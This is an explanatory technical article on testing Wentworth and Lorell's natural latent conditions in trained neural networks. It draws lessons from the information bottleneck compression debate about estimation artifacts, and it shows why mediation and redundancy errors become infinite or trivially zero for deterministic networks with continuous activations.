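# Measuring natural latent conditions in trained networks without estimation artifacts

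## What natural latents are and what it would mean to find one in a network

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the dependence between several parts of a system, and whose value an observer can work out from any one of those parts. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Given the temperature, two well-separated regions of the gas carry almost no further information about each other's molecules, and a thermometer shows the same reading in either region. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, developed the idea from late 2023 onwards, starting with the post *Natural Latents: The Math*. They wanted a condition under which two minds with quite different internals must share a concept. If one mind is a trained neural network and the other is a person, a researcher could use such a condition to identify when a pattern inside the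 network corresponds to something people already have a word for.

To use it that way, somebody has to check the condition on the activations of a real network, the numbers its neurons output while it processes an input. This is not routine, because the condition is a claim about amounts of information, and the results of earlier attempts to measure information inside networks partly reflected the estimators used. Whether anyone can test for a natural latent in a trained network at all depends a good deal on the exact definitions.

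### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The entropy H(X) of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. It equals the sum of −p(x) log₂ p(x) over all values x. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y.

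The mutual information between X and Y is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), and it is the same with X and Y swapped. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents*, an illustrated introduction, gives an example in which X and Y each take one of ten equally likely values. X and Y are always both among their first five values or both among their last five, but within each half they are independent. Before learning X, the uncertainty about Y is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Learning X leaves five equally likely values for Y, so the uncertainty falls to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

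Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the information that X and Y still share, on average, once we know Z. Suppose Z records which half the pair falls in. Then I(X;Y|Z) = 0, because Z accounts for all the dependence between X and Y. Conditioning on a badly chosen Z can also create dependence. Two independent fair coin flips share no information, but if we know whether they match, either flip determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is one bit.

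The KL divergence between a distribution P and a distribution Q is the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from P with a code built for Q. It equals the sum of P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)) over all x. Encoding fair coin flips with a code designed for 75% heads takes about 0.21 extra bits per flip. If Q gives zero probability to something that can happen under P, the divergence is infinite. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution in which each variable keeps its own frequencies but the two are independent. In the ten-value example, a code that ignores the link between X and Y uses 1 extra bit per pair.

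### Mediation and redundancy

The observables are the parts of the system, X1 and X2. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* defines a latent Λ as any further variable given by a conditional distribution P[Λ|X], which is a rule, random or not, that assigns a value to Λ given the observables. The activation of neuron 12 when the network runs on X is therefore a latent, since a latent need not be a hidden cause.

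The *Visual Guide* pictures a field of mixed tulips and sunflowers. Across the field, height and colour go together, since the sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips short and red. Within either species they don't, so species explains the whole correlation. This is mediation, and its exact form is

P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ].

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) measure departures from mediation by the mediation error, the KL divergence from the true joint distribution of Λ and the observables to the version in which the observables are independent given Λ. For two observables, this error equals I(X1;X2|Λ), the dependence that remains between them once Λ is known.

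Species also has a second property, called redundancy, because either the height or the colour is enough to identify it. In the exact case, there are functions f1 and f2 with Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). In the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell require H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) both to be at most some small ε, so that each observable nearly determines Λ. This condition uses the deterministic version of the redundancy error.

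The stochastic version asks for less. It requires only that I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2) be small, so that someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other. The two versions come apart when Λ contains noise. Take the species label and attach ten fresh coin flips to it. Height and colour reveal nothing about the flips, so the deterministic error rises by 10 bits. The stochastic error doesn't move, because the second observable is as ignorant of the flips as the first. In general

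I(Λ;X2|X1) = H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2),

so the stochastic error can never exceed the deterministic one. The March 2025 version of the paper by Wentworth and Lorell used the stochastic conditions, and the September version uses the deterministic ones. A computer-checked proof from August 2026, which *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* presents, links the two up to a constant factor.

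A natural latent has to satisfy both mediation and redundancy, and either condition alone is easy to satisfy. Alfred and Jeremy work through the simplest cases in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Every distribution has a constant latent, which has no redundancy error because there is nothing to learn about its value, but its mediation error is all of I(X1;X2). Every distribution also has a latent that copies X1, which mediates perfectly but has a redundancy error of H(X1|X2), the uncertainty about X1 that remains once X2 is known.

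Exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only when X1 and X2 obey a deterministic constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2), and are independent given its value. The ten-value example has this form, with "which half" as the constraint. If every combination of X1 and X2 has nonzero probability, no exact natural latent exists unless the observables are independent, in which case a constant is a natural latent. Noise in real systems usually gives every combination at least a small probability, so any natural latent found in practice will be approximate, and the value of the finding will depend on the size of the errors.

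### One part, or all parts but one

With more than two observables, redundancy can be strong or weak. Strong redundancy requires that any single observable give about as much information about Λ as all of them together, as a thermometer reading at any spot in a bucket of water does for the water's temperature. Weak redundancy requires only that any single observable can be dropped without losing information about Λ. The bias of a die satisfies the weak condition over 1000 rolls, since 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate, but it fails the strong one because a single roll gives very little information about the bias.

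*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a numerical example in which the strong and weak redundancy errors differ widely. A quantity θ follows a standard normal distribution, and the observables are 24 measurements of it, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The measurements are independent given θ, so the mediation error is zero. For this same latent, the stochastic redundancy error is 2.14 bits in the strong sense and 0.03 bits in the weak sense, a factor of about seventy. Both values follow from the remaining variance of θ after k measurements, 1/(1 + 4k), which is 1/5 after one measurement, 1/93 after 23 and 1/97 after all 24. For normal variables, the information that the remaining measurements add about θ is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the variances before and after them. The strong error is therefore ½ log₂(97/5) ≈ 2.14 bits, starting from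 one measurement, and the weak error is ½ log₂(97/93) ≈ 0.03 bits, starting from 23.

The usual remedy is to group the observables into two or three large chunks and require strong redundancy between the chunks. This reduces the error but does not eliminate it. With the 24 measurements split into two groups of twelve, the same formula gives ½ log₂(97/49), about 0.49 bits. Adding more measurements raises the error towards half a bit, because the variance of θ given two large groups is always about half its variance given one. The second group adds finer detail about θ, so removing the remaining error requires a coarser latent that omits this detail, such as θ rounded to one decimal place.

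Too much precision can stop a variable from being a natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Math* shows that the exact average frequencies of the faces over a long run of die rolls are not a natural latent, even though they approximate the die's bias. Anyone who knows the exact averages and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll by counting, so conditioning on the averages makes the rolls dependent, when it was supposed to make them independent. The uncertainty in an estimate of the bias prevents this, and the post warns that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point. An activation in a network is an exactly computed number with many digits, so it is more like the exact average than the uncertain estimate.

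Everyday concepts probably fall between the strong and weak conditions. As a commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* observed, nobody can recognize a dog from a single atom of it, but one could remove far more than one atom and still see a dog. Anyone testing a network therefore has to decide how large the parts are, and that decision can change the result by bits.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

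The main theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. Suppose Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant. Then Λ determines Λ′, up to

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ mediation error of Λ + 2 × redundancy error of Λ′.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe that carries all information passing between X1 and X2. Anything one can read at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so one can also read it in the pipe.

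For two observables the bound takes only a few lines to derive. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X1 removes and the part that it leaves:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), which is one redundancy error. Adding X2 alongside Λ′ can only increase the other term, which then splits into I(X1;X2|Λ) and I(X1;Λ′|Λ,X2). The first of these is the mediation error, and the second is at most H(Λ′|X2), the other redundancy error. The bound is the sum of the three errors.

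Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips the coin 1000 times, notes the median of the flips (heads or tails, whichever came up more), then flips it another 1000 times. The two batches are the observables. The bias is the mediator, and its mediation error is exactly zero because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is the redundant variable. The first batch determines it completely, and the second batch nearly determines it, except when the bias is close to one half.

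A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03. The chance that the bias lies that close to one half is about 0.06, and in those cases the median is uncertain by roughly one bit, which suggests a redundancy error of around 0.06 bits. A sum over all possible pairs of head counts gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Treating the two batches' redundancy errors separately halves this bound to 0.058, because the first batch's error is zero. A normal approximation puts the true value of H(median|bias) at about 0.04 bits, so the 0.12-bit bound is loose by a factor of three, which is tolerable.

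Neither variable in the example is a good natural latent as it stands. The two batches share close to 4 bits of information, by the same kind of approximation, and the median accounts for less than one of them, so as a mediator it leaves about 3 bits unexplained. The bias mediates perfectly, but no finite batch of flips determines its exact value, so Wentworth and Lorell usually speak of the bias "to reasonable precision". The person doing the measuring has to choose how much precision is reasonable.

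The theorem matters for translation between agents when a single latent satisfies both conditions. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but have different internal models. Alice has a natural latent, and Bob has some latent that explains the dependence between X1 and X2. Since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, Bob's determines Alice's, so his model contains her concept. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and the two are the same concept up to relabelling and a bounded error.

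Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents give Alice a guarantee that holds whichever latent Bob chooses. Bob could choose X1 itself, because X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, or he could choose X2. The guarantee therefore requires that X1 and X2 each determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

For a person and a network, the guarantee would let a researcher infer from two measured errors that the network represents, say, the species of a flower in some recognizable way, instead of having to hope that it does. This depends heavily on the assumptions that the network contains a latent that mediates and that it agrees with the person's predictions about the observables. Near-agreement may not be enough. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes a "tiny mixtures problem", in which arguably small differences between two agents' predictions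 sometimes allow large failures of the theorem.

### Observables and latents in a network

This leaves open what X1, X2 and Λ are when the system is a neural network. At least three assignments are sensible, and each is suited to a different question.

The assignment closest to the theorem takes parts of the input as the observables and a function of the activations as the latent. The observables X1 and X2 might be the two halves of a text, or the left and right sides of a photograph. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a run of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network with messy internals. The observables are the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. If an interpretability researcher finds directions in the network's activations that mediate between the two batches, those directions must encode the die's bias, perhaps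 along with other things. If the researcher instead finds directions whose activations one can estimate well from either batch alone, those directions must encode only information contained in the bias, and may encode just part of it, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Directions that meet both conditions are equivalent to the bias.

The choice of probability distribution matters here. The theorem is about the distribution that the agents' models assign to X1 and X2. For a language model, that is its own distribution over text, which one can sample by generating text with the model. It is easier to use the data distribution instead, by running the network on a corpus and counting. *Natural Latents: The Math* suggests thinking of the observables as having "true frequencies" that every agent learns, with each agent adding latents of its own. The data and the model's predictions would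 then coincide, but a real network matches its data only approximately, so errors measured on the data are errors under a distribution that differs slightly from the one the network predicts. An ordinary image classifier has no distribution over images, so the data distribution is the only one available.

A researcher can also take groups of neurons inside the network as the observables, such as two halves of one layer. The latent could be another function of the activations, or a label that people have given to the input. A natural latent would then be something that the layer stores in both halves and that accounts for all the statistical dependence between them, much as temperature does for two regions of gas. The distribution comes from running a dataset through the network and recording the activations, so the network's own predictions affect it only if the dataset includes text the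 network wrote. The theorem still holds for any two variables defined on those inputs, but it gives weaker support for translating between the network's concepts and a person's. People have expectations about flowers and sentences but not about neuron 4,000 in layer 12, so a person and the network have no shared predictions to agree on. A researcher can still test whether a human label is redundant across the two halves, or mediates between them.

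In the remaining assignment, several networks process the same input, and each network's activations are one observable. The networks that would have been Alice and Bob now supply X1 and X2. Redundancy means that one can read Λ off each network separately, which is a natural way to say that they have all learned the same thing. Mediation is much more demanding here, because both sets of activations come from the same input. If that input is a photograph, Λ has to carry everything about it that both networks retain, down to the brightness of the background. A latent such as "there is a dog" could be perfectly redundant and still leave a large mediation error. The distribution is again that of the data, over the shared inputs.

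*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* constructs a latent without starting from a guess. It redraws each observable from its distribution given all the others, and the new draws together form the latent. For three or more observables, if any latent satisfies the conditions well, this one does too, and its redundancy error is at most nine times the other latent's mediation error plus seven times that latent's redundancy error. So if the constructed latent scores badly, no much better latent exists. In the example with 24 measurements it scored 2.13 bits, which rules out every latent whose weighted sum is below 2.13 bits. But the method needs the distribution of each observable given the rest, which is easy to write down for normal variables and hard to obtain for images or text. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes looking instead for a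 latent with high total mutual information with the observables and low entropy of its own, because this is probably easier to compute than the two conditions themselves.

Wentworth expects that researchers will typically start with an internal signal that somebody has already found, by whatever method, and check whether it satisfies the natural latent conditions over some choice of variables. He expects them to compute the best possible latent from scratch less often, when they need to rule out better ones, for example when designing a toy environment with known natural latents. Starting from a candidate makes the practical task much smaller. If the candidate is a direction in activation space that seems to track a flower's species, the researcher has to determine one mediation error and two redundancy errors for two observables. When a reader asked whether such checks would be empirical,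 using samples and statistical tests of independence, or would work from the network's mechanism, Wentworth replied that this was a big open question.

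## What the information bottleneck experiments measured

The longest dispute over measuring information inside a network from its recorded activations grew out of the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999 for summarizing one variable while keeping its information about another. Let X be the input, Y the label and T the summary. A good summary has high mutual information with the label, I(T;Y), because it predicts the label, and low mutual information with the input, I(X;T), because it discards details that don't help predict it. The method minimizes I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y), where β sets how many bits of description one bit of prediction is worth. Each layer of a network is a summary of the input, so researchers can try to track both quantities for each layer during training. A plot of one against the other is called the information plane.

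### The compression claim

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked the layers of small networks in this plane during training and reported two phases. Over the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs after that, they slowly lost information about the input. The paper calls the second phase compression and argues that it is largely why deep networks still do well on inputs outside the training set.

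The inputs were the 4096 possible strings of 12 bits, all equally likely, and a fixed rule assigned each one a nearly deterministic yes-or-no label. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron applied the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. To measure a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's activation fell into for every input. They treated the resulting list of bins as the layer's state and used it to compute I(X;T) and I(T;Y). They repeated the procedure for 50 random sets of starting weights.

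The network is deterministic, so each input determines its list of bins. The measured I(X;T) is therefore the entropy of the list, H(Bin(T)). It reaches its maximum of 12 bits when all 4096 inputs have different lists, and it is zero when they all share one. A falling curve means that inputs that used to have different lists now share the same one.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that layers lose information about the input because of the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates the weights from small random batches of examples. Once the training error is small, the updates are mostly noise, and the weights drift at random within the region where the error stays low. On their account, this drift makes each layer as uninformative about the input as the task allows. They also explained that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple deterministic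 rule from a very complicated one, and recommended adding a little noise to fix this. But the networks in their experiment computed without any noise, and they binned the activations only afterwards, for the analysis.

### No compression with ReLU units

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same compression. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which was more common in practice and which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so they trained the network first, then divided the range up to the largest activation reached during training into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

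A model with a single hidden neuron shows why the choice of activation function matters. The input X is a standard normal variable, the neuron computes tanh(wX), and the analyst sorts the result into 30 bins. When the weight w is small, all activations are close to zero and share a few bins. As w grows, they spread out and the measured information rises. As w grows further, most inputs reach the flat ends of the curve and land in the two outermost bins. These bins start at activations of about ±0.933, which the neuron reaches when wX is about ±1.68. They hold about 9% of inputs when w is 1 and about 87% when w is 10. For very large w they hold nearly all inputs, and the measured information falls to about 1 bit, even though the neuron's exact output still differs for every input. With ReLU, half the inputs land in the bin at zero and the other half keep spreading out as w grows, so the measured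 information keeps rising.

Weights tend to grow during training, which is enough to produce a compression phase in tanh networks without random drift. Saxe and colleagues checked this by training with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset for every update and so adds no randomness. The tanh networks compressed just as much as they did with stochastic gradient descent.

The experiments also didn't support a link between compression and generalization. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed while it overfitted. Linear networks generalized well in one setting and badly in another, and didn't compress in either. Saxe and colleagues did find something like the original intuition in a task with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, where information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. But it fell while the network was fitting the labels, and total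 information about the input increased.

The original authors publicly rejected the critique and said Saxe and colleagues had estimated the mutual information incorrectly. Both groups had binned the activations of deterministic networks, so the objection also raised doubts about the original estimates. Over the next two years, other groups used other estimators. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed twenty studies, of which six found compression, five found none and nine had mixed results. The selection below comes from that review. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs. VGG16 and LeNet-5 are image classifiers. MINE trains a second network to estimate mutual information, and weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small.

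| How the group estimated I(X;T) | Network | Did the estimate fall during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Bins of fixed width | Small, tanh | Yes |
| Bins of fixed width | Small, ReLU | No |
| Bins reset at every epoch to follow the spread of activations | Small, ReLU | For some starting weights, not on average |
| Assumed Gaussian noise of fixed size | Small, ReLU | No |
| Assumed Gaussian noise, scaled to the layer's largest activation | Small, ReLU | Yes, late in training |
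| Bins combined with random hashing | MNIST, tanh or ReLU | Yes |
| MINE, apparently without added noise | VGG16 on CIFAR-10, ReLU | Yes, in the deeper layers |
| MINE with added noise | MNIST, tanh or ReLU | Only with weight decay |
| Kernel matrices | LeNet-5 on MNIST, sigmoid | No |

The rows on small ReLU networks are the most informative because the activation function stays the same, yet the answer on compression changes from no to yes when the analyst lets the noise scale follow the activations. The LeNet-5 result also conflicts with Saxe and colleagues' explanation, under which the sigmoid should have produced compression because it flattens at both ends, as tanh does.

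### The true value is infinite or constant

The studies disagreed about how I(X;T) changes during training, but in most of these networks its true value does not change. Saxe and colleagues had already remarked that it is generally infinite without noise. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved this for continuous inputs and many common activation functions, including tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU (a ReLU with a slight slope on the negative side).

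A one-dimensional example shows why the mutual information is infinite. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the neuron output it unchanged, so that T = X. With bins of width 1/1024, the binned activation gives 10 bits about the input, and each halving of the width adds another bit, without limit. An exact real number has unlimited digits, and a strictly increasing activation function preserves all the information in them. Adding layers or making them narrower doesn't make the mutual information finite.

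If the inputs form a finite dataset, the true value of I(X;T) is finite and does not change with training. Two different 12-bit inputs give a first-layer neuron the same weighted sum only if the weights at the positions where they differ cancel exactly, which almost never happens with real-valued weights. A strictly increasing activation function then keeps the two activations distinct. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so all n inputs keep distinct activations, T identifies X, and I(X;T) = log n. For the 4096 inputs, this is 12 bits.

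A ReLU layer can merge inputs and lose information, because any two inputs that produce negative sums at every neuron in the layer both come out as all zeros. This seems to happen rarely in practice. When Saxe and colleagues binned activations at the full precision of the computer's arithmetic, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, in both ReLU and tanh networks. Only the last and narrowest tanh layers dropped below 12 bits, near the end of training, once their neurons had saturated so far that different activations rounded to the same value.

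*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point by plotting the binned information in the 2017 model for a range of bin sizes. With wide bins, the curves rise and fall over training. As the bins shrink, the curves approach 8.3 nats at every epoch, which is the natural logarithm of 4096, or 12 bits. The true value is constant, so the changes in the curves came from the binning. By any strict definition, the compression in the 2017 plots was an estimation artifact. The 2019 journal version of Saxe and colleagues' paper likewise attributes the original claims to the assumptions needed to get a finite number out of a deterministic network.

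### What the binned information tracked

The artifact was quite regular and could still be informative. Fifty networks with different starting weights had followed nearly the same path. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the curves tracked the geometric clustering of activations. During training, a layer moves the activations for inputs with the same label closer together. Activations less than a bin width apart usually share a bin, so H(Bin(T)) falls.

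Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes, each forming a tight cluster of activations. If each cluster has its own bin, the binned information is 2 bits. For the same activations, it is zero if the bins are so wide that all four clusters fit into one, and log₂ 512, or 9 bits, if they are so narrow that every point has its own. Halving all the activations has the same effect as doubling the bin width, so a falling curve can also result from the whole layer shrinking. This plausibly explains why weight decay so often produces compression.

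Goldfeld and colleagues found evidence of clustering without binning, by measuring distances between the activations of pairs of inputs. In the 2017 model, trained with a small amount of noise added to each neuron, tight clusters appeared from the third layer on as training proceeded. When they retrained the model with a constraint on the weights that kept neurons away from the flat ends of tanh, the clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared apart from some early fluctuation. This version reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the version that compressed, and its test loss did not rise late in training as it had before. One pair of networks does not settle how compression relates to generalization, but the result is hard to reconcile with compression being the cause.

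Saturation is only one way to produce clusters. The same group found compression in a noisy version of the model with no nonlinearity, where the layers projected the inputs onto fewer dimensions. They also built a two-neuron leaky ReLU network that compresses, although Saxe and colleagues had suggested that networks with such activation functions do not.

In wide layers, binned information fails even as a measure of clustering. For an image classifier trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues used the coarsest possible scheme, with one bin for a neuron's negative activations and one for its positive activations. The binned information was about 9.21 nats in every layer they plotted at every epoch, which is the natural logarithm of 10,000, the number of test images. A layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible sign patterns, so each image gets its own pattern. Yet the pairwise distances showed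 that the fully connected layers were separating the classes after a single epoch, and the binned entropy of most individual neurons in the third layer fell slowly over training.

### Three separate faults

The dispute mixed up three faults that need different remedies. Any of them can also affect a test for natural latents on recorded activations, because mediation and redundancy errors are made up of the same kinds of quantity as I(X;T).

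One fault is trying to measure a quantity that is undefined or constant. If the true I(X;T) is infinite, or equals log n for every set of weights, better estimation cannot fix the problem. A perfect estimator applied to the 2017 networks would have returned 12 bits every time. The experiment has to measure a different quantity or use a different network, such as one with noise in its computation or a quantized one, which computes with a small set of activation values.

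The measured information also depends on resolution. Binning the activations, or adding noise to them for the analysis, makes the mutual information finite and well defined, but its value varies with the bin width or noise scale. For the tanh network that had shown compression, Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in the neurons' inputs instead of their outputs, which puts more bins near the flat ends of the tanh curve. Compression disappeared from most layers. They also described networks that compute the same function but have different measured information. For example, if a linear network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, dividing w₁ by ten and multiplying w₂ by ten leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the input is a standard normal variable, w₁ starts at 10, and the analyst adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden activation. The change then reduces the measured information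 from ½ log₂(1 + 100), about 3.3 bits, to ½ log₂(1 + 1), or 0.5 bits.

Sometimes the effect of the resolution is visible because the estimates are impossible. A later layer computes its activations from an earlier one, so it cannot hold more information about the input than the earlier one does. Geiger cites a network in which a hidden layer of 2 neurons fed one of 12, yet the binned estimate was higher for the wider layer throughout training. The wider layer has more bins to spread the inputs over. Geiger concludes that information planes from different estimators are not comparable, and that conflict or agreement between them is superficial. If so, most of the rows in the table above do not contradict each other.

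The remaining fault is error from finite samples. The 2017 experiment used every possible input, so its binned I(X;T) contains no sampling error, though it still misled readers. Larger experiments can rarely cover every input. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (Alomrani, 2021) gives an error bound that grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the layer and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples. With 30 bins per neuron, a layer of 3 neurons has 27,000 possible states and a layer of 7 has about 22 billion. The MNIST result of 9.21 nats is an example of having too few samples. When every image has its own bin, the estimate equals the logarithm of the number of images, so doubling the test set would add one bit without any change to the network.

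An estimate can be badly wrong even when the quantity being estimated is finite and sensible. Information about the label, I(T;Y), can't exceed log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for ten digits. Geiger mentions a network with a reported accuracy of 96.93% on MNIST, for which a noise-based estimate of I(T;Y) in the last layer was about 1 bit. Fano's inequality gives the minimum information needed for a given error rate. At that accuracy the minimum is about 3.0 bits if the digits are equally common, so the estimate was about a third of the minimum. Geiger suggests that the noise scale was badly chosen or that there was too little data. Checking estimates against Fano's inequality takes almost no computation and would catch many bad ones.

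### The compression debate in 2025 and 2026

The question remains open, partly because different papers still use the word "compression" for different quantities. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls the evidence for a compression phase inconclusive and many of the earlier analyses unreliable. It studies networks whose activations take only two values, where the mutual information is finite, and reports estimates only for layers where estimation is reliable. It concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalization. This paper deserves the most weight among the recent ones because it deals with all three faults before interpreting a curve. But it does so by changing the kind of network, so its results may not carry over to networks with continuous activations.

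*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) likewise attributes the inconsistent findings to estimators that are sensitive to their settings. It also suggests that the compression phase may be an artifact of particular activation functions, which is close to what Saxe and colleagues argued in 2018. The activation-function explanation is probably too narrow, since changing only the estimator has often reversed the result. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) used lossy compression of the data to make estimation tractable for high-dimensional layers. This can help when samples are limited, but not when the quantity being estimated is infinite.

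*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) starts from the finding that ReLU networks generalize well without a compression phase in the usual sense. It reformulates the theory in terms of synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have only in combination, and finds clear compression phases in many cases where the standard version shows none. The new measure may be better, but it can't vindicate the 2017 curves because they plotted a different quantity.

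Recent papers also still use the two-phase picture as background. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes I(X;T) as rising and then falling during training, without mentioning the dispute, and designs a training objective to enforce that behaviour. Whether the objective works doesn't depend on whether ordinary training behaves this way. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) extends the idea to large language models, treating their training as lossy compression, but notes the objections of Saxe and Goldfeld. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) still lists the findings side by side: no compression with ReLU in one study, compression with ReLU in another when the task contains irrelevant information, and both phases in VGG16.

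Nine years after the original experiment, researchers still disagree about whether networks compress. The narrower finding that many classifiers cluster inputs of the same class as they train has held up much better. Researchers can check it by measuring distances, without estimating mutual information.

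## Why the conditions become infinite or trivially true in a deterministic network

In the information bottleneck experiments, the true value of I(X;T) was infinite or constant, whatever the network had learned. Mediation and redundancy errors have the same problem. In a deterministic network, a latent read from the activations is normally a fixed function of the observables, Λ = f(X1,X2). If the activations vary continuously, almost every such latent has infinite errors. Computing the same errors on a finite dataset without rounding almost always gives exactly zero.

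### Infinite errors with continuous activations

The deterministic version of the redundancy error is H(Λ|X1). Wentworth and Lorell derive it by taking two copies of Λ and comparing the true distribution, in which the copies always agree, with one that draws each copy independently from the distribution of Λ given X1. The KL divergence between the two is H(Λ|X1). The derivation sums over the values of Λ, so it needs each value to have its own probability. When Λ is continuous given X1, two independent draws agree with probability zero. The comparison distribution then gives zero probability to an event that always happens under the true distribution, so the divergence is infinite. Each digit of Λ that X1 leaves undetermined adds to the error, and a continuous Λ has infinitely many such digits.

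Differential entropy, which replaces the sum over values with an integral over a probability density, could be used instead and is usually finite, but it depends on the units. If Λ is normally distributed given X1, with variance 0.1125, its differential entropy is about 0.47 bits. Dividing Λ by ten lowers this to about −2.85 bits, although X1 reveals just as much about Λ as before. If X1 determines Λ completely, the differential entropy is minus infinity, whereas a redundancy error should be zero.

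The stochastic version, I(Λ;X2|X1), doesn't help either. Fix X1 at some value x1. Then Λ = f(x1,X2) is a function of X2 alone, so X2 carries as much information about Λ as Λ carries about itself. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, use this step to show that I(X;T) is infinite, since I(X;T) ≥ I(T;T) = ∞ for a continuous T. Here it gives

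I(Λ;X2|X1=x1) ≥ I(Λ;Λ|X1=x1) = ∞.

The error is therefore infinite unless X1 alone determines Λ or narrows it to a discrete set of values. The two versions of the redundancy error are equal here because they differ only by the noise in Λ, and a deterministic network adds none.

Mediation fails because conditioning on Λ makes the observables depend on each other. Suppose X1 and X2 are single numbers and Λ is their average. Once we know Λ, X1 is still uncertain, but we can compute X2 from it as 2Λ − X1. So I(X1;X2|Λ) is the mutual information between a continuous variable and an exact function of it, which is infinite for the same reason as I(X;T). *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that an exact relationship over part of the range is enough to make the mutual information infinite. If that part has probability δ and we divide it into n equally likely intervals,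 the two variables share at least δ log₂ n bits, and this bound grows without limit as n increases.

The result is the same with more neurons. Let X1 and X2 be the two 256-neuron halves of a layer, and let Λ be a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted sum of all 512 activations. Given Λ, X1's part of the sum and X2's part must add up to a known number, so each part determines the other. Even if the halves are otherwise independent, this one shared real number is enough to make the mediation error infinite.

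A direction that uses only the neurons in X1 avoids some of this. X1 determines it, so H(Λ|X1) is zero, and conditioning on it adds no dependence between X1 and X2. But H(Λ|X2) is infinite unless X2 also determines it, so all three errors can be finite only if both halves contain exactly the same number. Suppose each half has a neuron that tracks the height of a flower, and the two neurons agree to nine decimal places but differ unpredictably after that. Taking one of them as Λ gives an infinite redundancy error with respect to the other half, the same as for a neuron unrelated to that half. The exact definitions therefore can't grade continuous latents as better or worse, which is the purpose of an approximate condition.

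#### ReLU neurons and shared inputs

Many ReLU activations are exactly zero, so their distribution is not fully continuous. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* describes it as a mixture of a continuous and a discrete distribution. The measurement usually still fails, because conditional entropy is an average over inputs, and if it is infinite on even 1% of them, the average is infinite. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) states that for a deterministic layer with continuous input, the mutual information is infinite unless the layer's distribution is purely discrete. ReLU layers can have a purely discrete distribution for some weights, for example if the inputs fall into separate clusters and the network is constant on each one.

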